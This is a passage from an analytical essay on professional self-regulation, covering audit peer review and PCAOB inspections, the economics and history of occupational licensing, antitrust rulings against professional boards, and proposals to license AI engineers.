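|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 6% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 29% |

Clients who left the worst firms seem to have learned from the reviews that the work was bad. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and changes in clients during the year before the review. After the review, clients reacted only to weaknesses that they probably couldn't have seen for themselves. (Hilary and Lennox decided which weaknesses those were, so this test is less objective than the first.) Firms with clean reviews were also less likely to have a client that the SEC had pursued over misleading accounts.

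There was also some sign that firms traded lenient reviews. Reviewers gave more favourable opinions to firms that didn't compete with them than to rivals, which Hilary and Lennox defined as firms within 50 miles or fellow national firms. Teams that the AICPA appointed were harsher than other reviewers, but they did only 14 of the 1,001 reviews.

These results mostly concern small firms. The median firm in the sample had one public-company client, only seven firms were national, and Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because its review came out during the Enron scandal. So peer review probably helped clients tell good small firms from bad ones. It could still have failed almost completely at the largest firms, which audited most of the companies whose collapse would hurt many investors.

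Lennox and Pittman (2010) showed that the new regulator, the PCAOB, used the old peer reviews to target weaker firms in its first round of inspections. Many firms then left the peer review programme, which continues for firms with private clients. According to CFO, Lennox still saw value in the old reports because they gave an overall verdict on a firm, which PCAOB reports don't.

### What inspection changed

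The effect of inspections is hard to measure in the United States because every firm that audits public companies became subject to them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found a comparison group abroad. The PCAOB must also inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in America, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, and an auditor who expects an inspection may issue more warnings as a precaution. But auditors usually have a motive to warn too little, because a warning can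 lead the client to leave.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, tested whether investors trusted reported profits more under the new system. If they did, surprising profits should move share prices more. The researchers could compare firms and clients because the first inspections reached them at different times, and they found that prices did respond more to earnings news under the new system. Inspection reports also seem to contain useful information about smaller auditors. *The Association Between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that companies whose small auditor had a deficient inspection had to offer a larger discount when they sold new shares.

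The evidence on audit inspections is better than the evidence on medical boards or engineering licences. None of these studies measures how many frauds inspections prevented, but they fairly consistently find that auditors behave differently when an outsider may read their files.

### Getting the questions in advance

Some auditors responded to inspection by cheating. KPMG was doing badly in PCAOB inspections when it hired several of the regulator's staff in the mid-2010s. One brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and an employee still at the PCAOB later sent more lists. KPMG partners had colleagues review those audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived.

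An inspection of 50 audits is useful because a firm that doesn't know which 50 will be inspected has to do all its audits properly. If it has the list, it can repair those 50 and neglect the rest. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner received a tip about an upcoming inspection and reported it.

The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training tests. Some staff had changed a setting on the firm's server to lower the pass mark, and a few passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. Ernst & Young paid $100 million in 2022 because dozens of its auditors had shared answers to the ethics exam for their accounting licence, and because the firm had misled the SEC's investigators. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating on training tests.

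The AICPA's system could not have imposed such fines, since its harshest penalty was expulsion. Still, the PCAOB needs inspectors who understand auditing, and most of them learned it at the firms they inspect and can return there for higher pay.

### Better audits or softer inspectors?

The PCAOB's most closely watched number is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest rates, from inspections of 780 audits at 143 firms:

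| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

Aobdia points out that inspectors can fault poor audit work even when the client's accounts are correct. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, counts one correction of published accounts among 312 inspected audits. The deficiency rates don't describe the average audit either, since inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, as Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* notes.

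The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because the regulator was changing at the same time. That year the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said his agency could take over the work with extra money and staff. According to Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?*, opponents argued that taxpayers would have to pay for it and that China probably wouldn't let SEC staff continue the inspections there. The Senate parliamentarian blocked the clause, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*.

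The SEC changed the PCAOB's direction without a new law. SEC Chair Atkins forced out the board's chair, Erica Williams, who had imposed record fines on audit firms, according to Ho in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. In June 2026, the new chair, retired Ernst & Young partner Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans to overhaul inspections, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 percent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

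CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025. The post estimates a 1 in 6,000 probability that the last drop would happen by chance. The PCAOB also dated the four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but two months apart in 2026. One explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. This is speculation, as the post acknowledges, and the law keeps the firms' objections secret.

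The calculation only rules out luck. It assumes that inspectors choose audits at random, so a change in how they choose could also produce the drop. If the board were doing favours for the most powerful firms, it's odd that small firms' results improved so much too. Leniency towards all firms or an improvement in auditing would explain that more easily.

The longer record makes some leniency plausible. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021, and 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Their audits probably didn't get twice as bad in two years and then three times as good in the next two, so some of the change must come from how strict the inspectors were. Regulators worldwide reported a slight rise in audits with problems in 2025, according to Accounting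 Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Logothetis says PCAOB staff are studying what caused the improvement.

Congress made the PCAOB independent of auditors, who had undermined its predecessor by refusing to pay, but left it dependent on the SEC. The SEC chooses the board's members and sets its budget, so it can weaken inspections even if audit firms keep paying for them.

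### Britain after Carillion

Britain had a scandal similar to Enron in January 2018, when Carillion, a construction company that also ran services for hospitals, schools and prisons, collapsed with liabilities of about £7 billion. KPMG had audited the company for all 19 years of its existence and had given its accounts a clean opinion the previous spring.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), already inspected the large firms. Its inspectors had looked at KPMG's work on Carillion, but KPMG staff had given them false documents, including minutes written after the event. In 2022 the FRC fined the firm £14.4 million for misleading inspectors, and in 2023 it added a £21 million fine for failures in the audits.

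A government review led by John Kingman concluded in 2018 that the FRC was too weak and too close to the firms, and recommended replacing it with a regulator that had stronger legal powers. The big firms agreed to run their audit businesses separately from their consulting arms. Successive governments accepted the idea of a new regulator, and the King's Speech of 2024 promised a draft bill. The bill never appeared, and in January 2026 ministers shelved it to avoid adding to companies' costs. As a result, the FRC can punish Carillion's auditors but still has no general power to punish company directors who aren't accountants for publishing misleading accounts.

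## Do licences and boards protect the public or the profession?

Professions usually say their rules protect the public, and they often cite a disaster as the reason for them. The table shows whether scandal (including disasters and crashes), competition or a state's own initiative came first for the main institutions in the four professions. Most of these institutions had more than one cause, so some of the labels are debatable.

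| Profession | Institution | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | American Medical Association's code, 1847 | Competition |
| Medicine | British medical register, 1858 | Competition |
| Medicine | State licences, in all 48 states by 1900 | Competition |
| Medicine | Separate British tribunal, 2012 | Scandal |
| Psychology | State licences, 1945–1977 | Competition |
| Psychology | American Psychological Association's code, 1953 | None of these; psychologists had moved into new kinds of work |
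| Psychology | Ban on national security interrogations, 2015 | Scandal |
| Engineering | First state licence, Wyoming, 1907 | State initiative |
| Engineering | Boiler code, 1915 | Scandal |
| Engineering | California's registration of civil engineers, 1929 | Scandal |
| Accounting | State licences, in 46 of 48 states by 1920 | Competition |
| Accounting | Compulsory audits, 1933–34 | Scandal |
| Accounting | Peer review of audit firms, 1977 | Scandal |
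| Accounting | Independent audit regulator (PCAOB), 2002 | Scandal |

The dates for doctors' and accountants' licences come from Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, a study of early American licensing laws.

A scandal came first in half the cases, but most of those cases were later additions, and they usually brought in outsiders or technical rules. The clearest case of a scandal producing self-regulation is peer review, which accountants set up to keep Congress from stepping in. Most of the early licences and codes came from practitioners who wanted higher standing or fewer rivals. So scandal mostly doesn't explain how professions gained their powers, and it did more to take those powers away.

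But a rule's origin doesn't determine its effects. Law and Kim retell a story from 1952 in which representatives of a trade ask a governor to license it. The governor asks whether they want to protect the public or create a monopoly, and they answer, "a little of each".

### Two theories of licensing

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) gives the standard account of how licensing can help when clients can't judge the quality of a service. It starts from Akerlof's lemons problem, which a minimum standard can ease by removing the worst practitioners.

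Leland found that minimum quality standards, such as licensing requirements, help in some markets but not all. They are most likely to help where clients care a lot about quality, get little from a poor service and will keep buying if the price rises, and where quality is cheap to provide. Most of these conditions hold for surgery but not for hair braiding.

Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Suppose a moderate standard leaves a town with 80 practitioners, each of whom serves one client at a cost of 40. The keenest client would be willing to pay 149, the next 148, and so on, so the price that fills all 80 places is 70. A strict standard would leave only 60 practitioners. They would be slightly better on average, so every client would be willing to pay 10 more than before, and the price that fills 60 places is 100.

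| | Moderate standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 80 | 60 |
| Price | 70 | 100 |
| Practitioners' total gain | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Clients' total gain | 3,160 | 1,770 |
| Total | 5,560 | 5,370 |

The strict standard leaves the town worse off, but each remaining practitioner makes 60 instead of 30. Raising the standard makes the service better and scarcer. Scarcity hurts clients, but practitioners can charge more for both scarcity and quality, so they have a reason to keep raising the standard beyond what the public would want. If the rule exempts people already in practice, even the 20 who would fail it have no reason to object.

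Even where licensing helps, certification would probably do better, according to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of Leland's paper. Certification still lets clients hire someone cheaper.

The economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler saw licensing mainly as a cartel. Friedman and Simon Kuznets reported in 1945 that American doctors earned more than dentists, even after allowing for doctors' longer training, and they blamed licensing. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation and get it designed for their benefit. They succeed because the gains go to a few people while the losses are spread across many. Suppose a rule costs each of a million clients $10 a year and the money goes to 1,000 practitioners. Each practitioner gains $10,000 a year, enough to make lobbying worthwhile, but hardly any client will write to a legislator over $10.

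Both theories predict that practitioners will lobby for a licence, that fewer people will enter the occupation and that pay will rise, so it is hard to tell which is right. Law and Kim point out that economists had often treated such findings as evidence of a cartel, though they fit the hidden-quality theory equally well. The theories differ on the quality of the service, which should improve if licensing solves the hidden-quality problem but stay the same or get worse if licensing only creates a cartel.

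### Why states first licensed, and whether it saved lives

Law and Kim studied eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930. They reasoned that quality is harder to judge in cities, where clients are less likely to know a practitioner's reputation. If states adopted licensing to solve that problem, urban states should have acted sooner. If practitioners' lobbying drove the laws, states with more practitioners per head should have acted sooner.

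Both predictions held when Law and Kim pooled the eleven occupations. When they analysed each occupation separately, urbanisation clearly mattered for four (architects, lawyers, doctors and vets), and the number of practitioners mattered for eight. Law and Kim favour the hidden-quality explanation because of the laws' later effects, although the separate results seem to support the lobbying explanation.

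Licensing slowed the growth of only four occupations: architects, dentists, doctors and vets. The last three sell directly to the public, and their mistakes can do great harm. States with stricter medical licensing had fewer infant deaths, maternal deaths and deaths from appendicitis. Their cancer death rates were no lower, as expected when doctors could do little about cancer. Stricter licensing had no detectable effect on doctors' incomes between 1929 and 1932, but it did lead to more malpractice cases, which a doctors' cartel would not have wanted. Law and Kim suggest that licensing made the local standard of care easier to define and so made doctors easier to sue.

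This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Practitioners may find it easier to organise in cities, so urbanisation could also be a sign of lobbying. Stricter licensing didn't reduce deaths from diabetes, even though doctors had insulin from 1922. The result for mothers' deaths relies on data from only two years, 1920 and 1930, as Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*.

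Anderson and colleagues' own study is much stronger. They looked at midwives between 1900 and 1940, when either a midwife or a doctor usually had sole charge of a home birth. Many states began licensing midwives in these years, and 18 of them had figures from both before and after licensing began. They compared the change in mothers' deaths in those 18 states with the change elsewhere over the same years.

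Licensing reduced mothers' deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births. The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if the whole fall came from those births and they were about as risky as the rest, deaths among midwives' patients fell by:

7.3 ÷ 40 ≈ 18%

Deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth didn't fall when states licensed midwives, which suggests that better hygiene in general doesn't explain the pattern. The effect on mothers was also larger in states that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school, and in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly. The evidence that licensing saved infants is weaker.

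The politics behind these laws looked a lot like capture. Doctors led the campaign and blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Several states also banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, which left that work to doctors. Although the doctors were largely pursuing their own interests, the laws saved lives.

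But these were first steps in an unregulated market, and in some states a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse. Tightening existing rules seems to achieve much less. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle, which found that Air Force recruits from the states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states.

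### What licences cost now

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses survey data from 2015 onwards to compare the same occupation in states that license it and states that don't, allowing for general differences between the states. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, while neighbouring Wisconsin doesn't.

Licensing an occupation raised average wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. It also reduced the occupation's total value to workers and clients by about 12 percent. Workers bore 70 percent of this loss, because higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of what the required training cost them. Clients valued the licensed service more, but the extra value covered only about 80 percent of the rise in price.

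Kleiner and Soltas explain why an occupation might support licensing that hurts its own members. New licensing laws often exempt people already in the occupation, who get the higher wages without paying for the training. Later entrants bear the cost, but they haven't joined the occupation when the law passes, so they don't object.

The study assumes that states choose which occupations to license more or less arbitrarily, but a state might license an occupation because it has had more trouble there. The study also measures quality by what clients will pay, a serious limitation when the case for licensing is that clients can't judge quality. If a licence prevents bad wiring that the homeowner would never have noticed, the study can miss the benefit. It leaves out harm to third parties too, such as a passer-by hit by falling scaffolding.

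The main results don't cover doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them. Kleiner and Soltas found that clients value a licence more in occupations that more states license. If that trend extends to medicine, licensing doctors does more good than harm, but nobody can test this because there is no state with unlicensed doctors to compare.

### A fifth year of college for accountants

Accountants offer a good test of a stricter entry rule. In the 1980s Congress held hearings on companies that had failed soon after auditors approved their accounts. The accountants' association, the AICPA, responded partly by requiring new members to have 150 hours of college credit instead of the usual 120, which in effect meant a fifth year of study. In 1988, 84 percent of the members who voted supported the change, which did not apply to them.

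Florida had required 150 hours for a licence since 1983, and every other state eventually followed, at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) used these differences in timing to compare universities in states that had adopted the rule with those in states that hadn't. The rule cut the number of first-time candidates taking the licensing exam by 15 percent. It deterred both strong candidates, who passed all four parts in one sitting, and weak candidates, who failed all four.

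To see whether the remaining accountants were better, Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 23,000 of them. Those who had qualified under the rule were promoted no faster and were no more likely to stay in public accounting. Supporters had promised that the rule would improve communication skills, so Barrios also compared the job descriptions on the résumés. Accountants with the extra year wrote slightly shorter descriptions of about the same complexity.

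The same data showed that accountants with master's degrees won promotion faster, so résumés can detect some differences, and the null result doesn't necessarily mean they are a poor measure of quality. The bigger weakness is that the study measured promotions rather than audits. An accountant who catches more fraud won't necessarily become a partner sooner, so the study can't rule out some improvement in audits. A large improvement is unlikely, though, because states usually didn't require the extra 30 hours to be in accounting or business.

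The rule also changed who entered the profession. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that entry fell 13 percent more among minority candidates than among others. Evidence on parents' incomes and financial aid suggests that the cost of the extra year explains much of the difference.

States are now dropping the requirement. CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025), which the outlet keeps up to date, counted about 42 states with new rules by June 2026. Missouri's governor signed a similar law in July (Hagy, 2026, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*). The mayor of Washington, D.C., signed another in August, subject to review by Congress (Hagy, 2026, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*).

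Most of these laws keep the 150-hour route and add another. Under the model that the AICPA and the state boards' association adopted in 2025, candidates can qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the exam (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). The new route takes about as long, but candidates spend the extra year earning a salary instead of paying tuition.

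The profession had defended the fifth year as a way to improve quality, but it gave way mainly because firms couldn't hire enough accountants. Some newcomers already share the incumbents' point of view. A 2026 graduate about to join Deloitte told CFO Dive that lower barriers would increase competition and make some work less profitable.

### Strict at the door, lenient inside

A licensing board decides who may enter an occupation and which members to punish. Allensworth's *The Licensing Racket* (2025) finds that American boards tend to be strict with applicants and unlicensed competitors but lenient with people they have already licensed.

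We'd expect this when practitioners hold most of the seats. An applicant is a stranger and a future competitor, while a practitioner facing discipline is a colleague with a family and a mortgage who may be standing in front of the board. Past and future victims usually aren't in the room. Board members can treat applicants and accused colleagues differently without being corrupt or even aware of any bias.

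Licensing can be strict about who enters an occupation and lenient with members who break the rules. For years, Tennessee required 300 hours of training before anyone could braid hair for money, yet its medical board gave a licence back to a doctor who had sold prescriptions while on probation.

Allensworth's evidence comes largely from watching boards in one state, so it tells us more about how members reason than about how often they get cases wrong. Legislatures also write many of the harsh entry rules, so board members don't deserve all the blame for them. Law and Hansen's results for medical boards suggest that adding a few outsiders may not change much.

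### What the courts stopped

For most of the twentieth century, American professions assumed that competition law didn't apply to them. A couple named Goldfarb, who were buying a house in Virginia, needed a title examination, which only a lawyer could legally perform. They wrote to 36 lawyers. Nineteen replied, and none would charge less than the county bar association's schedule of minimum fees. The state bar had warned that lawyers who habitually undercut such schedules might face discipline. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this was price fixing and that "learned professions" had no general exemption from competition law.

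The National Society of Professional Engineers' code banned members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The worry had some basis, since clients can't easily judge a design, but in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to consider whether it was true. The Court ruled that a private group can't defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition is bad for the public, because that is for Congress to decide.

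These cases concerned associations, but *North Carolina Dental* (2015) extended the same antitrust law to state boards that practitioners control without active state supervision. The case began after dentists complained to their board about non-dentists whitening teeth. Few of the complaints mentioned harm to patients.

The ruling soon affected other boards. Texas's medical board had required doctors to examine new patients in person before prescribing for them, and in 2015 the telemedicine company Teladoc sued the board under competition law. A judge blocked the rule while the case went on, and in 2017 the legislature allowed doctors to treat new patients remotely.

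Competition law leaves two large gaps in protection against capture. A legislature can still restrict entry by passing a statute, even if the profession wrote the bill, so the courts couldn't have used these rulings to strike down the 150-hour rule. And although competition law can stop a board from driving out rivals, it can't make the board discipline a dangerous member. It also limits what competing AI companies may agree to do.

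### Four questions to ask of a rule

No single sign separates protection from capture, but the evidence suggests four useful questions:

- Does the rule target a harm that someone has demonstrated?
- Does it bind people already in the field as well as newcomers?
- Do outsiders judge whether members have followed it?
- Does anyone enforce it after entry?

| Rule | Demonstrated harm? | Binds incumbents? | Outsiders judge? | Enforced after entry? |
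|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each new boiler |
| PCAOB audit inspections | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but strictness varies |
| Early midwife licences | Yes | Mostly | Often rivals | Mainly in cities |
| 150-hour rule | No | No | No | No |
| Dental board's whitening letters | No | No | No | Only against non-dentists |

The second question is probably the quickest to answer and the hardest to evade, because people who support a rule that binds them have to pay for it too. The answer can still mislead when the members are firms. A large firm can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, so it may welcome a rule that would ruin a smaller rival.

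Doctors were outsiders to midwifery, but they were not neutral because they competed with midwives for patients. A good outside judge knows enough to follow the case and has nothing to gain from the result. Such people may be scarce in a small field.

The midwife laws would have looked suspicious on this test, since rivals campaigned for them and often ran the exams, yet the laws reduced deaths. A bad score doesn't prove that a rule is useless, but it is a good reason to ask its supporters for the kind of evidence that Anderson and colleagues found. Accountants had no such evidence when they asked for a fifth year of college, and they still have none almost forty years later.

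## Should the people who build AI be licensed?

Anyone in the United States may build and sell an AI system without a licence. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to change that for commercial products by having a federal board license AI engineers who have the right training and can show they are competent. The board and professional associations would write binding technical and ethical standards. A tribunal would discipline engineers who broke them, and people harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice.

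Part of the case for licensing is about competence. During the Covid pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course, and hospitals used some of them. Sharma cites a review of 62 models that read chest scans, none of which was fit for clinical use, and blames basic errors in how people trained and tested such tools.

This argument is weaker for frontier developers, which can hire almost anyone. Most of their engineers know how to test a model properly but may not have the power to insist on it.

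### Helping an engineer refuse

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip two weeks of safety tests so that a model can launch before a rival's. Today the engineer can argue, give in or quit. Under Sharma's plan, the engineer could point to a written standard that requires the tests, not just a personal opinion. Skipping them would put the engineer's licence at risk, and the manager couldn't give the job to someone unlicensed.

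The tribunal makes that risk believable. A colleague or a member of the public could report an engineer who skipped the tests, and the tribunal could act in cases that a court would throw out because nobody could prove a specific injury. Malpractice liability also puts pressure on the manager. Sharma expects companies to pay for their engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, so an order to cut corners could cost the company money. An earlier version of the proposal, *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), said that a licensed engineer would have "the trump card on development decisions". More recently, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) reports a Fordham law professor's similar argument for an ethics code that would help developers resist pressure for profit.

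Engineers at Volkswagen would have benefited from a way to overrule management. The company programmed some diesel cars to limit their pollution only when they detected an official test. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recount in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* that software engineers objected to management but didn't go to the authorities. The extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

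*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) explains why people in that position tend to give in. Its example is a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the discrimination would make the tool perform worse, and management threatens to replace the developer for complaining. If someone less scrupulous takes the job, the developer loses a salary and the company still sells the tool.

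Strümke and colleagues would require a licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, and would have national organisations keep registers of developers. An employer would have no reason to fire a developer for refusing work if it knew that every other developer would refuse it too.

A lot depends on the word "every". Suppose 200 people could do the job, and each would independently refuse with probability *r*:

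chance that all 200 refuse = *r*²⁰⁰

If each of the 200 people is 90 percent likely to refuse, the employer is practically certain to find someone willing. The chance that everyone refuses is still only 13 percent if each is 99 percent likely to refuse, and 82 percent if each is 99.9 percent likely. So a licence that made refusal common wouldn't stop a determined employer who needed one replacement. It would work better against an employer who needed a team of 30, since at 99 percent only about two of the 200 would agree. Searching also takes time, which matters to a company in a race.

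Strümke and colleagues use medicine as their model because they think its code lets doctors refuse unethical work without fearing for their jobs. That is too optimistic, since British doctors who complained about dangerous colleagues risked their careers despite having a licence and a code. Strümke and colleagues admit that medicine's system isn't foolproof and that licensing AI developers might not have the effect they hope for.

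Companies face a similar dilemma, because one that holds back alone may lose business to a rival. Strümke and colleagues argue that licensing developers would solve this too, since no company could find people to do the unethical work. But a national register doesn't bind developers in other countries, so a company whose main rival is abroad could still lose business by holding back.

### What doctors have and AI developers lack

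By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that such principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and the doctor has a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer might build a system that an insurer uses to assess its customers. Those customers' interests may conflict with the insurer's, and the developer owes them no such duty.

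Auditors, like AI developers, don't have patients, but investors who have never met them rely on their work. A profession can therefore owe its main duty to strangers, although the history of auditing suggests that someone outside the profession has to enforce that duty.

Medicine has also had centuries to turn general principles into detailed rules. AI developers agree that systems should be fair, but fairness has different and sometimes incompatible meanings, and developers have to choose between them. Sharma replies that a profession can build such rules deliberately, as psychiatrists did with their manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years of drafting and field tests. That might work for AI that reads X-rays, but it's much less promising for frontier models, which change too much in six years. ChatGPT was released only four years ago.

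Finally, Mittelstadt finds that AI development lacks a way to hold developers to account, which a licence is supposed to provide. Mittelstadt suggests licensing people who develop high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, but also warns that talk of unethical individuals can distract from unethical companies, whose developers can only do what their employers allow.

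Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has a narrower objection. Choi has raised the possibility of holding ordinary software developers to a professional standard of care. But according to Sharma, Choi doubts that this suits AI, because the field is new and has no agreed standards. If competent developers work in many different ways, a malpractice defendant can find an expert to defend almost any of them.

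Sharma replies that the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because a licensing body would make engineers agree on some. Meanwhile, malpractice law would leave room for respectable minority views. This argument is reasonable up to a point, and medicine developed in roughly that way.

In an ordinary negligence case, a court can decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless, but in a malpractice case it has to defer to professional custom. If every AI company skipped the same safety test, skipping it wouldn't be malpractice. Sharma presents this deference as protection for diligent engineers, but it would also protect a careless industry unless someone outside the field set a minimum standard.

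### Who would need a licence?

Security expert Schneier (2024) sees the appeal of Sharma's plan in the blog post *Licensing AI Engineers* but doubts that it's feasible. Schneier doesn't give reasons, but readers offered some in the comments. One pointed out that anyone can download and run a model made anywhere in the world. Another noted that doctors work in view of their communities, while AI developers cluster in a few places and may never meet the public.

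Very few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator could find nearly all the developers it would need to license. Texas had a much harder task when it tried to license software engineers in general, and hardly anyone took the exam. Still, an American licence wouldn't affect a model that people download from abroad.

The board would also have to define what counts as AI engineering. Training a model clearly does, but it's less clear whether collecting the data or testing the result should. Sharma would let the board decide, so that the definition could change with the technology. That flexibility is useful, but North Carolina's dentists used similar discretion to treat teeth whitening as dentistry.

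Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, suggested in the Law Gazette in late 2023 that Britain should regulate AI professionals by what they do rather than by job title or degree. They would include anyone who develops AI systems for pay, even at a non-profit. This definition would avoid arguments over who is an "engineer", but it could cover thousands of people who make minor business tools. Sharma would exempt academic researchers and open-source contributors, on the grounds that they aren't building products for the public. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer might argue that it doesn't need licensed engineers to build a powerful model that it uses only inside the company.

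Large teams are a further difficulty because, as Mittelstadt notes, people can rarely trace an AI system's failure to one team member or decision, and team members may not feel responsible for the whole. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, where one answer was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule." Sharma would hold whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the data to the safety tests, much as an engineer who seals the plans for a bridge is responsible for its design.

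AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so a licence for people who write code would not cover most of the work. A licence for people who approve it would still apply, but approval is getting harder. If someone can carefully read 400 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. The approver would have to rely on tests and other AI systems, so a signature would certify the quality of those checks rather than a person's understanding of the code.

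AI coding could also leave fewer people qualified to sign. Junior jobs often give engineers the experience they need for a licence. In *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, Bellack (2026) thinks AI is wiping out the traditional junior software job and expects training to look more like that of the licensed professions. If so, companies may have to pay beginners mainly to learn, as hospitals do with new doctors.

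### Does reading a code change anything?

McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM's code of ethics affects what developers say they would do. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a company. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

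The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. The code made no statistically significant difference to either students' or professionals' answers to any dilemma. In a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to write software that would evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

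The study could easily have missed a modest effect. If the code had raised the share of professionals making the better choice from 50 to 60 percent, a standard test with groups of this size would have missed the change more than four times in five. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, which may have narrowed the gap. And participants only said what they would do, with no boss or salary to worry about. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

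The result still suggests that publishing a code will not be enough. Mittelstadt cites an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), which surveyed 217 software practitioners, notes that codes like the ACM's often lack guidance that people can act on. Sharma's plan includes detailed standards and penalties, so the experiment tested only the plan's weakest part.

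Real cases may teach more than principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. But it fits the approach psychologists took in their 1953 code, which printed real incidents beside the rules.

### Naming a few people instead

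A government could license only one role in AI development. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) proposes an accredited "AI Architect" who would certify a product, as a chartered civil engineer does. A company would need the architect's certificate before it could label the product "Trustworthy AI". An architect who certified bad work could face discipline or a lawsuit, which would make it easier to refuse to certify it. But if the label is optional, the company can sell the product without it.

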